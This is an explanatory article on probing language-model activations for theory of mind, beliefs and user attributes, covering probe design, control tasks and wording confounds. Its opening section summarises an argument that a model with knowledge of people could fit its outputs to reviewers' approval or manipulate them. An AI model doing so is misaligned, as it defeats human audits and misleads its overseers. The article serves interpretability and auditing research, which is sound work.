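# Probing neural networks for concepts of persons, minds and deception

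## What is a probe, and why look for concepts of people and minds?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. Researchers run inputs through the network, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fit the classifier to predict some property of the inputs from those numbers alone. If the classifier predicts well on inputs that were not used to fit it, the numbers carry information about the property. Probing is a method in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks learn and how they compute their outputs. It flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and much of the early work looked for features of language such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

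Probing for concepts of people and minds meets a different need, which is to check whether a model lacks them before anyone relies on its ignorance. A developer might train a model to know chemistry and nothing about human minds, using reaction tables, spectra and papers, and removing whatever seemed to be about people. Questioning the model can't show whether this worked, because a bad answer can have more than one cause. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the general point with a driver who fails to bring her children home from school. She may have no map, or she may have a good one and have met a closed road. Similarly, a chemistry model that gives bad answers about what somebody believes may lack the knowledge, or may have it but never have learned to answer questions of that kind, so the developer has to look inside the model.

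The case for wanting such a model comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their leading argument is about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and human reviewers like the design. If the system knows only about transit, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the reviewers, so their approval is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a programming error does less harm in a system that has no knowledge of human preferences to misapply, that a good psychological model of people makes them much easier to manipulate, and that a system containing human values gives hostile actors something to threaten. They also worry that a detailed enough model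 of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims, though they think this last risk adds only a little. They do not claim the arguments are decisive. The audit argument looks the strongest, since it assumes only that human judges sometimes make mistakes.

It also holds only if the knowledge is missing, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that information about humans leaks in through other subjects. A transit system is for people to ride, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. Filtering the training data can work for a narrow subject. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three language models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and removed knowledge used as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Minds are a much broader subject, since people turn up in nearly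 every kind of text, including chemistry papers.

### What to look for

The knowledge that matters most here is theory of mind, which psychologists define as the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs one does not share. They test for it with the false-belief task. The best-known version is the Sally–Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith developed in 1985 from earlier work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

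The right answer is the basket, and the test depends on Sally being wrong about where the marble is. If she had watched Anne move it, a child could answer correctly by pointing to wherever the marble is, without thinking about Sally. When her belief differs from the facts, the child has to keep track of her belief or follow some rule that happens to give the same answer, a possibility that matters a good deal for machines.

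The story also provides convenient data for a probe. An experimenter can write one version in which Sally sees the move and another in which she does not, then label each by whether her belief is true or false.

### Activations

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to the vector at every position:

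new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give different positions in the text and copies information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) then transforms each position's vector separately. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position while the network processes a given input. Researchers can also record the output of a single attention head before it is added to the sum.

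So whoever builds a probe must decide where to record. Position matters because most language models process text from left to right, so at the word "basket" near the start of Sally's story, no activation can reflect a move that comes in the next sentence. A sensible choice is the final token, or the word at which Sally returns. Layer matters too, and researchers usually try them all. But testing many locations inflates the best score. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to probe at one position. If each probe is tested on 100 stories and none is better than chance, the best will still score around 66% (assuming their errors are independent). The experimenter should therefore choose the location using one set of stories and report the score on another.

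Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a probe takes the whole vector of activations rather than looking for one neuron that responds to false beliefs. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, which are combinations of numbers that rise and fall together. A linear probe looks for such a direction.

### Fitting a linear probe

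The experimenter starts with labelled inputs, say 2,000 Sally–Anne stories with varied names, objects and containers. Half get the label y = 1 (the character's belief is false) and half y = 0. The network processes each story with its parameters frozen, and the experimenter saves the activation x at the chosen layer and position. The experimenter then fits the probe on about 1,500 of the stories and sets the rest aside.

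The probe itself is one line:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b; σ squeezes the total into a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the belief is false. Fitting means adjusting w and b to make the average cross-entropy as small as possible:

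loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

On a false-belief story a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, while 0.1 costs about 2.3, so the loss punishes confident mistakes heavily.

The next step is to test the weighted sum on the held-out stories. This test is essential because an activation may contain 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum with that many free weights can generally fit any labels on 1,500 examples, even random ones. Success on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the property. A property is linearly decodable if the weighted sum predicts it on examples outside the fitting set. The test is stricter when those examples also use new names and containers.

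Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of cases the probe labels correctly when every score above a threshold, usually p = 0.5, counts as a "yes". It depends on the threshold and on how common each label is. If 95% of the stories contained no false belief, a probe that labelled every story "no" would have 95% accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three false-belief stories score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true-belief stories score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 labels four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. There are nine ways to pair a false-belief story with a true-belief one, and the false-belief story scores higher in seven of them,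 so the AUROC is 0.78.

### How much of the score is the probe's own work?

A probe is itself trained, so a good score may reflect what the probe has memorised more than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags for categories such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right on new sentences only by recognising each word and having memorised its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

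| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags. But the large nonlinear probe learns the control task's meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

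For the Sally–Anne probe, a control task might give each character's name a random label and use that label for all of the character's stories. The right control depends on which shortcut a researcher wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

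*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested getting the label from a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This technique scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared on Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. To explain the conflict, the paper disputes the assumption behind control tasks that the representation contributes nothing to predicting random labels. This objection is reasonable, because activations do encode which word is present, and Hewitt and Liang themselves suspect that word identity is easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the real property is missing.

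*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the probe's effort more directly. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which her probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 at p = 0.99. The sum over all the data is the cross-entropy again, in bits. Bob also needs the probe to decode the message, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it to him. A probe that has found a simple regularity takes fewer bits to describe than one that has memorised a long list of arbitrary facts.

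Voita and Titov compute the total code length in two ways. Their variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. In their online code, Alice sends only the labels, in growing blocks. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, so a regularity that shows up in a few examples shortens the code early on.

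With a two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The codelengths differed far more, at 85 and 470 kilobits with the variational code and 96 and 515 with the online code. On the word-embedding layer beneath, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). The variational method also prunes neurons that don't shorten the code overall. On the first layer, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

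They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones and probed for parts of speech again. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, and the code grew from 209 to 273 kilobits. A network can pass along a lot of information about its input without having learned to use it, so results from probing the chemistry model need to be compared with results from an untrained copy.

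### Decodable, used, or a concept

Suppose the Sally–Anne probe scores 95% on new stories and passes its controls. The modest conclusion is that one can decode from the activations whether the character's belief is true or false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that even this claim is well defined only once one fixes the model, the location, the definition of the property and the data. They cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones scored 62–75%. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", the score rose to 99%.

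A stronger conclusion is that the network uses the information, meaning that later computation depends on it. Yetman compares this to a street map, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it as well as about the streets, though a traveller uses only the information about the streets. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in producing that behaviour. Probing can provide evidence about whether the information is present and, when the probe is simple, whether the rest of the network could exploit it. Testing the causal role requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the network's behaviour. In work of this kind from 2021, recounted in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural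 Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026), Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations and found that how well a probe had read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the network has a general concept of false belief. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that is reusable and stays the same across contexts. On that definition, the direction that separates Sally's stories should also pick out stories in which a general is deceived about the enemy's position or a buyer is misinformed about a price. Many probes fail such tests. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on the language model LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the experimenters negated the statements. Accuracy then fell sharply,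 in some cases to below chance, which showed that the probes had not found truth. A belief probe could similarly depend on the wording of the stories, which one can check by giving a classifier the words alone.

These distinctions determine how alarming a positive result is for the chemistry model. Scientific papers often mention earlier authors who turned out to be mistaken, so a direction that tracks "claim that somebody later corrected" could score well on false-belief examples drawn from those papers, even if the model has no theory of mind. Evidence that the network doesn't use the information would be only partly reassuring, because further training might lead it to do so. If the probe finds nothing, the concept may still be present, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a low score among the improper uses of probes. A probe also tests only for the property that somebody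 thought to label, which is one reason auditors turn to sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into recurring features without labels.

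## Can a character's belief be read from a language model's activations?

For simple stories, a character's belief can be read from a language model's activations, though less accurately than the facts of the story can. The founding study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), used two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Its stories came from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in templates.

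In one of these stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk, and gave the text to the model without asking it anything.

Each text gets two labels. The protagonist's label records whether Noor would believe the statement, and the reader's label records whether it is true. Zhu and colleagues call this reader, who knows the whole story, the oracle. They treat the oracle's label as the model's own belief, which is an extra assumption because the label records only what is true in the story.

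| What Noor saw | Statement | s | m | Reader's label | Protagonist's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap | Almond milk | 1 | 1 | True | True |
| Saw the swap | Oat milk | 1 | 0 | False | False |
| Missed the swap | Almond milk | 0 | 1 | True | False |
| Missed the swap | Oat milk | 0 | 0 | False | True |

(Columns s and m are explained below.) The two labels differ only when Noor misses the swap, so only the false-belief stories can distinguish them.

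For each text, Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head at the final token, when the model has processed both the story and the statement. They then fitted a separate linear probe to each head for each label. In Mistral, many heads gave the reader's label accurately, in all but the earliest layers. Most heads were no better than chance on the protagonist's label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random splits of the data, the average for the best protagonist head was a little lower:

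| Mistral probe | Best head | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's label | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist's label | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both labels at once | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

DeepSeek showed the same bias towards the reader's label.

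When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral directly what the characters believed, it answered correctly for 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones. The best probe of its activations was much more accurate, so the activations contain more information about the characters' beliefs than the model's answers show.

### Why the protagonist's label is harder

Let s be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if she didn't. Let m be 1 if the statement matches what is in the pitcher now and 0 if it doesn't. The reader's label is m. The protagonist's label is true exactly when s = m, because Noor accepts the up-to-date statement if she saw the swap and the outdated one if she didn't.

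Now suppose a linear probe has only s and m to go on. It computes w₁s + w₂m + c and answers "true" when the result is positive. To get all four cases right it would need:

- saw the swap, almond milk: w₁ + w₂ + c > 0
- missed the swap, oat milk: c > 0
- saw the swap, oat milk: w₁ + c < 0, which is the same as −w₁ − c > 0
- missed the swap, almond milk: w₂ + c < 0, which is the same as −w₂ − c > 0

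When the four inequalities are written in "greater than zero" form, their left-hand sides add up to zero, which gives 0 > 0. So no choice of weights works. This is true even if the network stores s and m along different directions in its activations, because a weighted sum of those activations is still a weighted sum of s and m plus a constant.

Such a probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if they are equally common. Ordinary fitting wouldn't find that solution, because with equal numbers of each case, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives every text a probability of 0.5. A probe could therefore score at chance on the protagonist's label even if the head carries both pieces of information.

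So if a linear probe reliably beats 75%, the network must already have combined what Noor saw with the content of the statement, and the probe is detecting the result. The network perhaps does this by computing which milk Noor has in mind and comparing it with the one in the statement.

By this standard, Zhu and colleagues' result is positive but rather weak. The baseline is 75% rather than 50%, and the best head averaged 78.3%. They tested their ten best heads against this baseline, and all ten scored significantly above it after a correction for ten comparisons. However, those ten were the best of about a thousand, and the 100 splits reuse the same stories, so the uncertainty is larger than the confidence interval (77.4% to 79.2% for the best head) suggests.

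The probe for both labels at once reaches 79.0% accuracy, against a chance level of 25%. Zhu and colleagues take this to show that single heads encode both points of view together, but a probe doesn't need to combine s and m to tell the four cases apart.

This probe computes a separate weighted sum for each case and picks the largest, so it can identify the case from a head that stores s and m separately. The published figures suggest that some heads do store them this way. A probe on layer 12, head 27 identifies the right case 79.0% of the time, which would yield the right protagonist's label at least as often. But the ten best heads for the protagonist's label alone are all in layer 10, and the tenth scores 76.5%, so layer 12, head 27 can score no higher than that when probed for this label alone.

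Zhu and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units, and accuracy rose overall. But the probe's hidden layer can itself combine information from the activations, so the gain is weak evidence of how much Mistral had already combined.

### A belief, or a missed update?

A network could combine the two clauses without a general concept of belief. It could compute whether the statement is true and then reverse the result whenever the story contains "does not see". That rule gives the right answer in all four milk cases. A similar rule would fit something without a mind, such as a laboratory inventory that nobody updated after moving a bottle.

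*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Much of the difficulty in these benchmarks comes from keeping track of the state of the world. When models had a reliable record of that state, the remaining gap in their belief reasoning was much smaller than their overall scores had suggested.

Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that their probes found more than a quirk of BigToM. The words that most affected the belief directions were those for the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the world, and whether the character noticed it. They also probed the models on ToMi, an older benchmark with quite different wording. In one ToMi story, Evelyn leaves a cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Heads that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the other (the correlation was 0.86 in Mistral),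 and the belief directions for the two benchmarks were moderately similar.

This makes it unlikely that the directions depend on one style of story. But Evelyn and Noor both miss a change, so a rule about missed changes would carry over just as well as a concept of belief would. A better test would use false beliefs with other causes, such as a lie or a bad inference.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, partly addressed this question by comparing beliefs that the text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. They found a small set of directions in the activations, copied the values along them from one story into another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Directions fitted on stated beliefs also controlled the answers about inferred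 ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of their full effect in models without instruction tuning. The model therefore handles the two kinds of belief at least partly in the same way.

The directions they share don't seem to be specific to belief. They had 89% to 95% as much effect on the model's answers about the cup's real colour as on its answers about belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the colour in a general-purpose "slot" and uses other directions to separate belief from reality at the point where it answers the question. If so, someone could use a probe to read "blue" from the slot perfectly and still not know whether it was Anna's belief or a fact about the cup.

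The model may not work out a character's belief until the text requires it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, which Steele and colleagues build on, Prakash and colleagues describe how a model that is asked about a character's belief goes back to what the character saw. If so, Zhu and colleagues were sensible to end each story with a statement about the milk and to probe after it.

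### Size, fine-tuning and prompts

Zhu and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models of the same size with one form of prompt. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) varied the model size, the fine-tuning and the prompt. They used the Llama-2 family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used the BigToM stories and probed at the final token, but they probed the full activation at each layer instead of the separate attention heads.

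Probes predicted the reader's label easily in every model, reaching 95% even in the smallest Pythia. That score is suspiciously high for such a small model, and BigToM may partly explain it. In many of its stories things change for the worse (flowers wilt, a cat crushes the tomatoes), so the statement describing the worse state tends to be true.

Accuracy on the protagonist's label rose with model size, to about 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap is likely due to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. The Pythia figure is well below 75%, so it is no evidence that the network had combined s and m. Bortoletto and colleagues also report that the best accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size. They tested five Pythia models but only three Llama-2 models, and a line can easily fit three points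 closely.

Fine-tuning mattered more than size among the smaller models. It raised accuracy by up to 29% for Llama-2-7B and 26% for Pythia-6.9B, enough for them to match or beat untuned models about twice as large. Larger models gained less. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that learning to converse may help a model represent other people's beliefs, as social communication does for children. Alternatively, fine-tuned models may just be better at checking a statement against a story. Either way, a chemistry model that passes an audit before fine-tuning should be audited again afterwards.

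They then repeated the probing with four altered prompts:

- ten random tokens before the statement
- a second, irrelevant statement from another story
- the words "In the end" before the statement, to make clear which moment it refers to
- a sentence in the story giving the character's initial belief

None of these affects what the character believes at the end, yet only the last improved accuracy on the protagonist's label. The other three generally lowered it, including "In the end", which was expected to help. Accuracy on the reader's label hardly fell, with the irrelevant statement lowering it only to around 95%.

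So the model's representation of other people's beliefs is the more fragile of the two. The irrelevant statement may be a harsh test, because it comes last in the paper's example and the probe reads the final token, which is then part of a sentence about a water valve. But that can't explain the effect of the random tokens, which come before the statement.

Bortoletto and colleagues also checked whether their probes had memorised the training examples. They reduced each activation to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted probes to those alone. These probes generally recovered most of the accuracy with less than a tenth of the original dimensions, which counts against memorisation. The final version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), added control tasks and again concluded that the representations have real structure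 but that changes to the prompt easily disturb them.

### Belief probes on video

Written stories usually say who saw what. Video can, at least in principle, make the model infer this. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 1,296 pairs of short videos and texts in which two agents move between three rooms on a grid, and a closed door hides whatever happens behind it. They probed each attention head of two models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL.

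Many heads, from the middle layers to the last, did well on the protagonist's label, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a small group. Li and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the grid world. Their labels may also have made the task easier. They counted an example as correct only if both the point of view and the belief were right, so a head could score well partly by encoding whose point of view was given. The accompanying text also describes what each agent perceives, so the models didn't have to rely on the pictures. Li and colleagues set aside only 148 samples for fitting and validation, and the quarter used for validation is very few for choosing the best of many heads.

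In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the written descriptions with first-person footage of real activities, and asked about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. They paired the same video and question with either the correct answer or a wrong one, and fitted probes to tell the two apart. The probes worked best on the middle layers, and the signal weakened in later ones. The signal was clearest for questions about goals, which the model also answered best.

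This is harder to interpret as a finding about mental states. A wrong answer about someone's goal may just describe something unlikely to happen in that kitchen or workshop, and a probe could pick it out for that reason. Unlike the milk stories, the set-up doesn't contrast what the wearer believes with what is true. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's representations differed between questions about goals, beliefs and actions, which is some evidence against a single representation of the wearer's mind used for all three.

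### Desires, nested beliefs and larger models

The evidence for desires is weaker than for beliefs. BigToM's stories state the character's desire (Noor "wants to make a delicious cappuccino"), so decoding it would mostly show that the model had processed that sentence. The goal questions in the video study are closer to what an auditor would want, but they have the drawback just described. A desire probe needs stories in which two characters do the same thing for different reasons, so that the action alone doesn't reveal the desire.

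Second-order beliefs, or beliefs about someone else's beliefs, have been studied even less. ToMi contains questions about them, but Zhu and colleagues don't score these separately. Preliminary results from Steele and colleagues suggest that a model handles "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" by reusing the slot for ordinary beliefs, with separate directions for selecting the nested belief.

A belief test can easily mislead if the story gives away the answer. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on second-order questions when the story mentioned only one colour, because the model could copy that colour. When the story also gave the cup's real colour, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. A probe trained on the one-colour stories could likewise score well by detecting the colour mentioned rather than a character's belief.

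The largest model in these probing studies is Llama-2-70B, from 2023. Steele and colleagues worked with newer models, up to Qwen2.5-32B, but they changed activations rather than fitting belief probes. In their tests, models with 3 billion parameters failed to track reliably which of two painters a character had seen, while models with 7 billion succeeded. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors, but outside researchers don't have the weights needed to examine their activations. Given the trend with size, models of that class probably carry more decodable information about beliefs than Mistral-7B does, but the published probes don't test this.

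## Is the probe reading mental states or only wording?

A probe can use anything in the activations that predicts the label, and information about specific words is often the easiest to use. If some words occur more often with one label than the other, a probe can score well by detecting them, so a high score alone doesn't show that the probe tracks what a character believes.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes this problem in classifiers used to find out whether a model saw a given text during training. Researchers often compare texts from before and after the model's training cutoff. On several of these datasets, Das and colleagues showed that a classifier with no access to the model could tell the two groups apart, because older and newer texts differ in topic and style. A probe trained on the same texts could get much of its score from those differences.

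### Words that go with the label

Stories about beliefs contain many wording cues that a probe can use to predict the label. If every false-belief story contains "does not see" and every true-belief story contains "sees", a probe can predict the label from the word "not" alone. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by pairing each story with both a true and a false statement, so "does not see" appears equally often with each label. If a story mentions the box twice and the basket once, a probe may also pick the right container just by detecting the repeated noun.

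Templates make the problem worse. Suppose an experimenter produces 2,000 stories by putting different names and objects into 20 templates, then splits them at random into training and test sets. Nearly every template will appear in both. A probe that has memorised phrases from the templates will do well on the test stories, and the large number of stories will make the result look much more reliable than it is.

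Even the verb of belief is a cue. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested the answers, though not the activations, of 41 models whose weights are public. They used 192 short passages like Sally's story, and in half of them the first character stays to see the object move. Each passage broke off at a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the old and new locations. (Every passage mentioned each location twice, and the order varied, so repetition gave nothing away.)

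Controlling for whether John had seen the move, the models on average favoured the old location more after "thinks" than after "looks". The effect was stronger in larger models. The 613 people who had completed the same passages in an earlier study also showed it, and their effect was near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks it's in the box" weakly implies that it isn't there, and that a model could learn this from how people use the word "thinks".

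Using this cue doesn't require much skill at tracking beliefs. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their answers according to whether John had seen the move, and the best models got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. In the chemistry papers, the verb "believed" alone might be enough to identify the earlier authors who turned out to be mistaken.

### Controls for wording

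The most direct control is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the language model. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. An n-gram classifier counts sequences of n neighbouring words or characters, so it can treat "does not see" as a single item. Either classifier should use the same training and test examples as the probe. If its accuracy is 0.95 and the probe's is 0.96, the probe's result is little evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

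A low score for the word classifier is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too simple. In the milk stories, a linear classifier can't combine "does not see" with the content of the statement, just as a linear probe can't combine s and m. Nonlinear classifiers on the words are therefore worth trying as well.

The experimenter can also hold out phrasings by expressing each label in several ways, fitting the probe on some of them and testing it on the rest. A probe that has learned to associate "does not see" with false beliefs can't use that association when the test stories say "was asleep at the time" instead. The phrasings may still share vocabulary, so the experimenter should fit and test the word classifier on the same split.

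Another precaution is to end both versions of a story with identical text and record the activation there, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the word at its own position. This achieves little on its own, because attention copies information forward from earlier words, and an activation at the end of the story can easily encode that "not" occurred near the beginning. The precaution works best together with held-out phrasings.

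Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure shows what score to expect by luck, which can be well above 50% with few examples and many layers. This control can't show whether the probe reads only wording, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the words as well as its link to the belief. A probe that relies entirely on the word "not" will therefore pass. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measures memorisation instead.) Where every story with a given phrasing has the same label, the experimenter should shuffle labels between whole phrasings, because shuffling them between individual stories makes chance results look less variable than they are.

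An experimenter can test a specific rival explanation by varying it independently of the label. To separate false belief from negation, for example, the experimenter would write false-belief stories with a negative ("Noor does not see the swap") and without one ("Noor misses the swap"), and do the same for true beliefs. If a probe fitted on the stories with negatives detects false belief, it should also work on the stories without them.

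### Can a probe read a user's age from a chat?

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot was inferring about them. They needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status but could find none, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. To get a male user, for instance, they told the model that the user was male and asked for a conversation that reflected this.

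Chen and colleagues then added a sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations at the last token of that sentence. Linear probes fitted on 80% of the conversations predicted the attributes in the other 20% with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 at the best layer. They took this as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. Accuracy also generally rose from layer to layer, which suggested to them that the probes weren't simply picking up information from the raw text.

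Accuracy that rises with depth is weak evidence that the probe reads an inference about the user rather than the wording of the conversation. The added sentence is the same for every user, so the activation at its last token contains no information about the user before the first attention layer. That information has to arrive through attention in later layers. It could be the result of an inference about the user's age or the fact that the conversation mentions grandchildren, and accuracy would rise with depth in both cases.

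*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested the wording of the released conversations directly, with classifiers that used only single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone (95% interval) | Probe on the added sentence | Probe on the user's last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
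| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four probes on the added sentence score within the interval for wording alone. The probes in the last column, which Chen and colleagues fitted to steer the model, do slightly worse than the word classifier on every attribute.

A classifier that saw only the imaginary users' side of the conversation scored 0.91 to 0.98, so most of the cues are in what those users write. Some cues are also specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

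Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user. The prompts asked for conversations that revealed the attribute, so the word classifier was bound to find it. The word classifier's success doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' other evidence. When they added the directions from the last column's probes to the activations, the model's answers changed in the intended way on 93% to 100% of their test questions. This shows that the directions affect the model's answers, but it doesn't make the 0.98 more informative.

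### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The same paper proposes a general way to read probe scores. It calls the property that the probe predicts the target T, the full input I, and some restricted part or description of the input O. For numerical targets the score is R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor accounts for. Garg defines two reference points and the distance between them:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

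ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T) is how much the target varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, once one knows O. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could get from the whole input. A bad probe can score below the floor. The normalised score gives the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

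normalised score = (probe's score − floor) / headroom

Garg applied this to probes by Gurnee and Tegmark that use Llama-2's activations on a place's name to predict its location. For places around the world, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model gets 0.91. With the ceiling set to 1, the probe recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77% of the headroom. For places within New York City, spelling alone gives 0.33, because many of the names contain boroughs or numbers, and the largest model's probe gets 0.36. That probe recovers about 4% of the headroom, which is well within the uncertainty of the floor.

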